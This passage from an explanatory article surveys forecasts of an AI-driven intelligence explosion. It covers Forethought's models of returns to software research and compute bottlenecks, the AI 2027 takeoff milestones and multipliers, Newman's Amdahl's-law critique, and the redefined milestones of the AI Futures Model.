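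Greenblatt's harshest criticism was that GATE effectively leaves out superhuman AI. An AI that matches people at every task has reached the top of the model's scale. According to Epoch's documentation, the planner then stops using compute for training, because there is nothing left to automate. GATE is therefore a poor guide to anything after full automation. Even its 95th-percentile scenario gave a much slower takeoff than the one Greenblatt considered most likely.

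### Erdil's forecasts in 2026

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since given forecasts that differ from GATE's. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil himself said 10% to 20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

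Erdil traced most of the disagreement to how far AI can improve itself with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. An intelligence explosion would require that self-improvement to continue through many orders of magnitude, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence that it would. Kokotajlo expects current AI's weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research.

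Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, six years after the date given by GATE's median parameters. That is still much earlier than Erdil seemed to expect in 2025. Patel's interview that year with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated the GATE project, opened with a segment titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil also no longer sees the automation of physical work as far off, and expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

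## Models of a software-only intelligence explosion

Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, has modelled a situation that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about, in which AI improves itself on a fixed pool of compute. Its software-only models cover much less than GATE or the Full Takeoff Model. They assume that AI does all the software research while the number of chips, their design and the money to buy more stay fixed. Forethought uses them to examine whether progress would keep speeding up or get one large boost and then fade.

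Two Forethought papers from 2025 framed the debate. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, works out the condition for runaway progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates the speed and size of that progress. Both papers begin at the point where AI has already taken over all software research, which is roughly where the Full Takeoff Model ends.

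### More researchers against harder problems

Suppose software efficiency doubles. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the easy improvements are gone, and the next doubling takes more work than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger, and r is enough to settle it:

1. Software efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
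2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it.
4. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers, each doubling takes b times as long as the last, where

b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, b is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the previous one and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, b is about 1.19 and each doubling takes 19% longer. The dividing line is r = 1, where the doubling time stays constant. These differences compound, as the table shows for a case where the first doubling takes one month.

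| r | b | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | 164 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, software would double infinitely many times in a little over nine months, which is impossible because software must eventually hit a limit. Davidson and Houlden therefore make r fall as software approaches a ceiling, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point.

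Software progress can still speed up dramatically when r is below 1, because its speed also depends on the initial jump from automation. Davidson and Houlden guess that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a central guess of 8. If software efficiency used to double every eight months, an eightfold jump would cut that to one month. With r at 0.8, progress would then slow, returning to the old pace after 12 doublings. Those doublings would take about three years instead of eight.

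Davidson and Houlden put the chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%. They count years at the recent overall pace, which includes gains from bigger training runs, so software alone would have to match the current combined progress from software and chips. The probabilities depend on r, which they place between 0.4 and 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 40% less time.

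### Estimating r from the past

No one has observed AI doing all the software research, so the estimates come from periods when people did it. Researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected the published figures and added a new one. The published figures include two from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and one that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho calculated from computer chess in 2024. The last column shows b, calculated using the formula.

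| Field | Estimate by | r | Range | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | 0.59–1 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Mainly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |

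Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The main difficulty is estimating how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research effort at the leading companies triples every year. A common estimate is that pre-training efficiency also triples, which makes r exactly 1. The paper also lists estimates of 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 10 times a year when post-training is included. With the same growth in effort, those figures would put r at 0.4 and 2.1 respectively.

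Tadepalli argues that r is only half of the condition for an explosion. Eth and Davidson start with AI that can do every research task, but in Tadepalli's model the share of tasks AI can do rises gradually and never reaches 100%. If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's formula. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. An explosion needs a return above 1 on both efficiency and learning new tasks, and a high return on one can't make up for a low return on the other.

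The efficiency return is the r in the table, 1.07. Tadepalli bases the other return on the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still had to do, and calculates a return of 3.45.

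The higher figure is less convincing. It depends on the assumptions that AI can do every task below a certain length and that METR's 96 test tasks vary in length the way real AI research tasks do. Some of the work that matters most, such as high-level planning, takes researchers little time.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulation runs, with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges for each run. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of runs. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Companies could therefore resolve much of the disagreement by publishing how fast their software is improving.

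Cunningham and colleagues also drop the requirement of full automation and check whether the loop sustains itself today. They multiply three quantities:

- the software progress that extra research effort buys, which is the return of about 1 above
- the research effort that a more capable model adds
- the capability that better software adds, about 6.5 on a scale built from Epoch's capabilities index

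If the product exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates with no extra staff or chips. For that to happen, the middle quantity, which is the unknown one, must be at least 1/6.5. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported were real, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%, which is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration. Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.55-fold gain implies less than 3% a point. But the gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

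### Experiments need chips

The models above assume that research needs only enough AI labour. But with hardware frozen, the compute for experiments doesn't grow when the number of AI researchers does. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson ranks it among the strongest objections to a software-only explosion.

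How much damage the objection does depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in each case:

| σ | How labour and experiment compute combine | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Enough labour can make up for scarce compute | r > 1 |
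| Exactly 1 | Each has a fixed weight, as in Greenblatt's equation | r × labour's weight > 1 |
| Below 1 | Fixed compute eventually caps research, however much labour there is | Progress would have to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers |

The condition in the last row is very hard to meet. If it held, AI software would already be improving at an accelerating rate without any growth in staff or chips.

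The condition in the middle row is also hard to meet. Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55, so r would have to exceed about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill give compute two thirds of the weight and labour one third, so r would have to exceed 3. With that weighting, even their own estimate of r for language models, 1.89, falls to an effective 0.63, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, one input can evidently replace the other. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, limited compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

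They then repeated the estimate, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Chip-hours have become cheaper, but experiments at the scale of the newest model have become more expensive because the models have grown so much. Companies kept paying for those experiments anyway, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

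So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what one thinks researchers need. The optimistic result is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They say their checks left the conclusions qualitatively unchanged, but in one check, which calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 means that compute becomes a bottleneck, although the margin of error includes 1.

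Whitfill and Wu's weakest input is research compute, which they assumed was one third of training compute for every company in every year. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Because Whitfill and Wu's estimates depend on changes over time, a wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but the pessimistic result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe these findings as inconclusive.

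People who expect a software-only explosion can reply that researchers don't have to test ideas at full scale. If a trial at a thousandth of the size predicts the result well enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale trial. Whitfill and Wu allow for this but hold the skill of extrapolating constant. AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating would in effect get more experiments from the same chips. Whether they could keep improving is an open empirical question, and the answer matters a great deal to whether a software-only explosion is plausible.

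How soon compute becomes the limit also depends on how much of it companies now have per researcher. Even if σ is low, a company with an enormous data centre and a single slow researcher could speed up its work many times over by hiring more researchers before compute became the limit. Real companies are nowhere near that extreme, but their chips have been growing somewhat faster than their staff, so they may have room to add AI labour before compute limits them. But companies that devote most of their research compute to experiments presumably think they need those experiments.

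Neither reply deals with training compute. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that pre-training methods have improved faster for large runs than for small ones, by about 2.5 times a year against 1.5. Some improvements seem to help only in larger training runs. Researchers measured r during years when training runs were growing four- or fivefold annually. Part of the software progress they measured might not happen if hardware stayed fixed, which is a reason to distrust every r in the table.

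### Letting the chips grow

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) widens the boundary in two steps. It distinguishes three feedback loops, and the type of explosion depends on how many of them AI drives.

| Explosion | What AI improves | What delays each gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Very little, as better software runs on existing chips |
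| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Factories have to make the new chips |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Companies have to build the factories |

They expect AI to take over the software loop first, then chip design, then chip production. Software research and chip design are done at a computer, while producing more chips also takes construction, machinery and eventually robots.

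Each loop makes an explosion more likely, because improvements anywhere add to the supply of AI researchers. The simplest calculation adds the returns together. If doubling research effort produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 5 doublings of computation per dollar, which was Davidson's 2023 figure for hardware, then AI labour doubles 5.8 times. This is far above the threshold of 1, which software alone would not reach. This is why Davidson and colleagues think a chip-driven explosion remains possible even if a software explosion never happens or soon levels off.

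The sum treats a better chip as available as soon as AI has designed it, but in practice the wait for manufacturing would dominate the early stages. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect the wider explosions to start more gradually, though these could become very fast later. They also estimate that the wider explosions could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, compared with the 6 to 16 that Davidson and Houlden estimate for software.

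Chips don't need an explosion of their own to change the forecast. Ordinary growth is enough. Let software double s times a year and compute c times a year. The AI workforce then doubles s + c times a year, and once growth settles down, software doubles r times as often as that:

s = r(s + c), so s = rc / (1 − r)

The world's stock of AI chips goes through about 1.7 doublings a year, or one every seven months. If the compute that runs AI researchers grew that fast and r were 0.8, software would settle at nearly seven doublings a year, more than four times the pace of a yearly tripling. With the same r, the software-only model predicts that progress slows indefinitely. Holding compute fixed is harmless in a forecast of a few months, but over several years it can change the forecast from steady, fast growth to a continuing slowdown.

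Revenue from better AI creates a further loop by paying for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that in principle this loop could sustain an acceleration without gains from software research. They expect it to be slower than the software loop, and it is more exposed to politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

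The type of feedback loop also affects who controls the resulting AI. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, because a leading developer already owns everything it needs. A full-stack explosion would need chipmakers, equipment suppliers and builders in many countries.

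## AI 2027: from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

Forethought's software-only models begin when AI already does all the research. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, starts its takeoff earlier, when AI does all the coding at a leading company but people still choose the experiments. The fictional American company OpenBrain reaches that point in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December.

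In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why they think progress could be that fast. Lifland said in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the supplement helped the team space out the milestones, but that they changed little because moving the story's dates would have required so much rewriting.

The forecast holds compute fixed, so OpenBrain gets no more chips for training or experiments and can't train a model with more computation than it used for its AI coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because software improvements take effect sooner than chip improvements.

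### Thirty times the staff at thirty times the speed

The starting point is the superhuman coder (SC). A company has one when 5% of its compute would be enough to run 30 AI agents for every human researcher it employs, with each agent finishing the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Speed is measured by how long a task takes, excluding time spent waiting for experiments, so an agent may be several copies of a model working together. The agents must also match other top coders in those coders' specialities. The 5% is roughly the share of compute the two forecasters expected companies to be spending on AI labour for research by then.

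The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to meet the same standards for number and speed, but it is compared with the company's best researcher across that person's whole job.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide software research into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply). A superhuman coder (SC) only has to do the implementing, while a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to do both. In Epoch's six groups of tasks, an SC's work is roughly Build and Run, and an SAR also has to handle Decide, Design and Analyze. With an SC, OpenBrain's best scientists direct large teams of agents that carry out their plans. The forecasters expect implementation to be automated first because coding data is plentiful and it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running.

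An SC may still have some research taste, though the forecasters' guesses about how much differ slightly. In *Timelines Forecast*, a companion piece on when the SC will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expect the first SC to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a frontier company. The takeoff forecast puts its taste at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's researchers.

Two milestones come after the SAR. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median and best researchers, measured in doublings of the value of their work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) meets a similar standard in every cognitive task, but is compared with professionals across the whole of each field.

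| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027, by assumption |
| SAR | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

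"Human-only years" are the time OpenBrain's staff would need to reach the next milestone with the same chips but without using the new AI for research. Dividing those years by the progress multiplier gives the calendar time.

The multiplier compares OpenBrain with an imaginary version of itself that has no AI researchers and whose human workforce kept growing at its past rate. If the comparison used the actual workforce, a company could raise its multiplier by firing people. The comparison leaves out part of what AI contributes, because the imaginary company may still use models to generate training data.

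### Why coding a hundred times faster gives a factor of five

A superhuman coder (SC) provides 30 agents for every researcher. Each agent works 30 times faster than the best human coder, and all are more skilled than the average coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore suppose that coding goes about 100 times faster. Researchers would then spend nearly all their time on work that the SC hardly speeds up, such as waiting for experiments and discussing what to try next.

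Under Amdahl's formula, coding a hundred times faster gives a fivefold overall speedup only if coding is about 81% of the work. The forecasters argue that abundant coding labour lets a company learn more from the same chips. They get their multiplier by estimating each way of doing so separately, not from the share of time that coding takes.

| Effect of an SC | Factor |
|---|---|
| The company can switch its chips to whichever project matters most | 1.5 to 3 |
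| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Agents catch bugs beforehand and stop runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more variables or rules out more confounders | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of one model share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest effect comes from reducing the time chips sit idle. Companies spread their chips over many projects partly because a single team can't keep all of them busy. A team that normally gets 20% of the compute might go only 1.5 times faster with all of it, because most of the chips would be largely idle while the team wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one ends, so the same team could go about five times faster for as long as the company gave it all the compute.

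Multiplying the factors gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The forecasters rounded this down to 5 and called it a guess. They had left out some factors that would raise the estimate, such as the superhuman coder's modest help with choosing experiments. A reason for a lower estimate was that the same method gave an implausibly high answer for the superhuman AI researcher.

### Three estimates for the SAR

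For the SAR, they tried three methods.

The first estimate multiplied the superhuman coder's factor of 5 by further factors for a superhuman AI researcher. Such a researcher would design better experiments, and its research taste would add a factor of 2 to 8 from the quantity of its thinking and 1.5 to 5 from the quality. The product was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland felt this was too high and gave it little weight.

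The second method builds an SAR workforce up from OpenBrain's existing staff, using small surveys where they had them:

1. Make every researcher 30 times faster. The chips don't get faster, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 0.6 times their current speed. The forecasters lowered this to 0.4, since frontier research probably needs more compute. Extending the pattern to a thirtieth gave them 22%, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7.
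2. Add 30 times as many researchers. They estimated a further factor of 3 by brainstorming what the extra workers could do, such as watching every experiment and putting more thought into each design.
3. Make everyone as good as the best. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company matched its best researcher than if everyone matched its median. The median answer was 6.25. Real companies already have some excellent people, so the forecasters took the square root, 2.5.
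4. Allow for copies that all think alike. They "wildly guess" a factor between about 0.25 and 0.95, which roughly halves the total.

The result is 26, with an interval of 8 to 139. The first step contains a small error. The formula given for extending the pattern produces 26%, which would make the 7 nearly 8. The choice of 0.4 matters more, because the poll's answer of 0.6 would raise the 7 to about 14 and double the final figure. But 0.4 fits Greenblatt's equation, which gives about 6.5 for the same case.

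The third method used a survey about a very similar scenario. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five AI researchers from leading companies, who were asked to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster. The researchers expected compute for experiments to become a bottleneck. They estimated that AI progress would go about 1.5 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because the question was about overall progress and they attribute about half of that to training compute. They then multiplied by 2.5 to account for having only top researchers and got 24, with an interval of 5 to 112.

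AI 2027 settles on an estimate of 25 and describes its two survey methods as converging surprisingly well. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. Only the step-by-step method includes a penalty for copies that think alike, and applying that penalty to the interview estimate would cut it from 24 to about 12.

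The interviews also suggest that multiplying the factors together overstates the gain. The five researchers separately estimated the gains from better debugging, better prioritisation, smaller experiments and fancier ones, and the product of their estimates averaged 14, nearly three times their direct estimate. These gains overlap, since a team that already runs tiny experiments has less compute to save by stopping them early. The forecasters discarded the factor method for the SAR but kept it for the SC, where they had no survey to check it against. If the method exaggerates the SC's multiplier as much as it did in the interviews, that multiplier is about 2 instead of 5.

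### Four human years in under five months

To estimate the gap between SC and SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked what the SC might lack.

| What separates the SC from an SAR | Probability | Human-only years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | 0 |
| Skills that need new training environments but no more compute | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Skills that need more compute, or algorithms good enough to do without it | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |
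| A scientific obstacle, such as AI that needs too much data to learn | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |

The 15% partly reflects how badly people have predicted which skills would be hard for machines. Learning to do very long coding projects might also teach an AI most of what a researcher needs, such as noticing when it is stuck. In that case, a great engineer and a great scientist might differ mainly in what they know.

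For the next two rows, OpenBrain could build training tasks such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or picking the best research ideas of the past six months using only data from before that period. Reliable answers to train on are hard to find. The forecasters note that people would already have faced this problem in building the SC, which has to write code that faithfully carries out a scientist's intentions.

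AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that there is no gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and otherwise a median gap of four years of human-only work. The AI R&D progress multiplier grows exponentially from 5 to 25 as the company gets closer to an SAR.

| Human-only year | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Second | 7.5 to 11.2 | 1.3 |
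| Third | 11.2 to 16.7 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 16.7 to 25 | 0.6 |

The total is 4.8 months, or 0.4 years. The general formula is

calendar years = human-only years × (1/start − 1/end) / ln(end/start)

where "start" and "end" are the two multipliers. Including the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median gap from 4 human-only years to about 3.4, which takes 0.34 calendar years. The simulation's median is 0.3 years, with a 10% chance of more than 0.95.

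If the multiplier stayed at 5 until the SAR arrived, the four years of work would take 0.8 calendar years, twice as long as predicted. The faster prediction depends on AI that is partway from SC to SAR already helping to choose experiments. That is plausible, since research taste probably wouldn't appear overnight. But if AI's choices were of little use until they matched those of the best people, 0.8 years would be the better estimate.

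Under this formula, the gap depends more on the guess for the SC's multiplier than on the guess for the SAR's, because the company spends most of the gap near its starting speed. Cutting the SAR's multiplier from 25 to 12 lengthens the gap from 4.8 months to 6.4, while cutting the SC's from 5 to 2 lengthens it to nearly nine. The simulation used fixed multipliers, so its intervals reflect uncertainty about the human-only years but not about the multipliers. The four human-only years would take about nine and a half months with the multipliers at the low ends of their 90% intervals (3.4 and 8), and less than two months at the high ends (10 and 139).

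Lifland told AXRP that the biggest weakness of the method was probably the human-only years, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Researchers can say how much a lack of compute would slow them down, but nobody has tried to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher by hand. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a somewhat longer gap, with a median of 0.55 calendar years and a 10% chance of more than 2.1.

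The whole forecast also assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, which was earlier than its forecasters expected. Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Lifland thinks that if AI turns out to need much more computing and research to become a superhuman coder, it will probably also need more to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to the speed of a takeoff that begins in, say, 2035.

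### The steps after the SAR

The forecasters estimated the later gaps by assuming that every doubling of cumulative research multiplies the value of the AI's work by the same amount. In their estimate, AI matches a median OpenBrain researcher after 10 human-only years of cumulative research and reaches the SAR after another 5, an increase of half. The gap from the SAR to the SIAR is twice as large, so cumulative research has to grow by half two more times, from 15 to about 34, which takes another 19 human-only years.

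If the step from median researcher to SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the same method would give 60 years. This sensitivity is why the intervals are so wide. The same kind of calculation gives 95 years from SIAR to ASI, with a range up to a million years.

These numbers imply that AI's research ability doubles about four times whenever cumulative research doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this with Davidson's r of 1.2. Four is also above the range that Davidson and Houlden gave. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's method misses part of the progress, because it mostly measures how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match old performance. Better algorithms can also do things the old ones never could with any amount of compute. They suggest that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. The argument supports a value above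 1.2, but it doesn't show that the value is 4.

The multipliers rise too. The eight friends estimated a 3.25-fold gain from everyone having the best researcher's taste rather than the median researcher's. Two such steps multiply the SAR's 25 by about 10, which gives 250 for the SIAR, and the forecasters apply a further factor of 8 for ASI. The median gaps total 118 human-only years, which the forecast compresses into about a year. The median takeoff lasts 13 months measured from the SC and nine months measured from the SAR.

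### A bet against Amdahl's law

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected critics to invoke Amdahl's law, and argued that doing one part of research better can make up for doing another part slowly. Suppose AI chose experiments so well that the company learned three times as much from each one, but gave no help in carrying them out, and carrying them out took half of researchers' time. Research would go at least three times as fast, even though Amdahl's formula would cap the speedup at 2.

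The writer Steve Newman found this reply unconvincing in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). It would work if progress were simply the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, but companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and excelling at one of these doesn't replace the others. A company that can't tell whether its model's answers to subjective questions are good will struggle to improve them, however fast it does everything else. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late, so it can't help the SC much.

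Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but no help with the other ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the whole process can't go more than 100 times faster. The forecast's multipliers exceed that limit, reaching 2,000.

Several people replied, including both forecasters. Greenblatt, who did not work on *AI 2027*, pointed out that an SAR by definition has no such gaps, because its weakest relevant skill has to be good enough to replace the best human researchers. Even if the SAR were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, it would do them 30 times faster, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Kokotajlo said that the analysis already accounted for the bottlenecks, but stressed its uncertainty.

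Newman accepted much of this in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. The disagreement came partly from the milestones' names. Newman took "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) to mean AI that excels at what people with that job title do, while Greenblatt thought an SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman would never have guessed that, and asked the forecasters to list what the milestones covered.

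Lifland answered that the tasks include everything researchers and engineers now do inside AI companies to make AI better at AI research, but probably not data collection. Lifland admitted to not having put much effort into drawing the line, and thought it mattered less than Newman supposed. A coding project that takes months involves many vague decisions that are hard to check, so an AI that could handle one would already have many of the skills research needs. If that is right, AI's abilities will be less uneven by the time there is a superhuman coder, and the exact list of tasks will make little difference.

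The broad definition makes the multiplier of 25 easier to defend but the SAR harder to build. Newman also concluded that reaching the milestones might take longer. The forecast's estimate of four human-only years rests on broad guesses about training environments and scientific obstacles, and the forecasters didn't go through the tasks an SAR would have to master. If the gap were ten human-only years, it would take about a year to cross instead of under five months.

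The definition doesn't protect the SC in the same way, since people still choose the experiments and can hold up everything else. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on Newman's blog Second Thoughts, notes that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and that automating 80% of their work would fall far short of a fivefold speedup because progress also depends on chips and data. The multiplier of 5 therefore depends on the claim that abundant code lets a company get more out of its chips. Similarly, Lifland more recently told AXRP that a company with unlimited coding labour soon runs short of experiment compute and of good ideas about what to run, and so expects any very fast intelligence explosion to come mostly from research taste.

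Greenblatt thought Newman should have concentrated on compute from the start. To reach a multiplier of 25 with the same chips, the SAR must learn far more from each experiment. Scott Alexander, who rewrote much of the *AI 2027* story, makes the optimistic case in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently and that algorithmic progress has accounted for about half of AI scaling since 2020.

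Greenblatt roughly extrapolated that if a company's best employee uses compute ten times as well as its median employee, an AI two such steps above the best would use it 100 times as well as the best. Greenblatt saw no sign of the gains levelling off within the human range and found the figure reasonable, but nobody has observed a researcher beyond that range. Overall, Greenblatt judged the forecast's multipliers too high and its human-only years somewhat too long, which on balance means a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

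In December 2025 the forecasters reported that an error in the companion forecast's code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the SC, making the SC's median date about nine months too early. Correcting it would barely change the step from SC to SAR, because the error matters mainly when multipliers are close to 1. That month the AI Futures Project also replaced both forecasts with a single model that starts from a weaker coding milestone.

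## The AI Futures Model: a milestone redefined, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project replaced its two *AI 2027* forecasts with a simulation called the AI Futures Model, which predicts when AI will take over coding and how fast progress will go after that. Like the old takeoff forecast, it covers only software research, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues redefined the milestones. Their predicted dates also shifted by several years, then moved most of the way back during 2026.

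### Replacing the staff

The superhuman coder (SC) of *AI 2027* had to match a company's best coder, work 30 times faster and run in 30 copies for every researcher. The new headline milestone is the automated coder (AC), which only has to replace the company's coding staff. To define it, the AI Futures Project imagines a leading AI company as it is today, but with no human coders and with AI using 5% of its compute. The AI is an AC if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

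The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says more simply that a company has an AC if it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares using only AI with using no AI, so a company could have an AC and still keep its engineers because the two together do better than either alone.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) kept its name but no longer needs the thirtyfold speed or numbers. It now has to qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's compute, match the research taste of a human research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's best researcher. The AC's compute budget is larger because companies now use more human labour for coding than for choosing experiments.

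The new definition sets a much lower bar. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier of 26 for the old SAR, extra speed contributed a factor of 7, extra numbers 3, and having only top researchers 2.5. The new definition requires only the last of these. An AI that met it might also be fast and numerous, since programs are easy to copy, but a forecast of an SAR in 2027 no longer implies that.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must still exceed the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher, but the forecasters now measure that gap in standard deviations. If the best researcher is better than 99.9% of the relevant population, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is about 9.3 above it.

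Other milestones go beyond AI research. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists at nearly every cognitive task. With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once with half the country's AI compute. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to do the same jobs and exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

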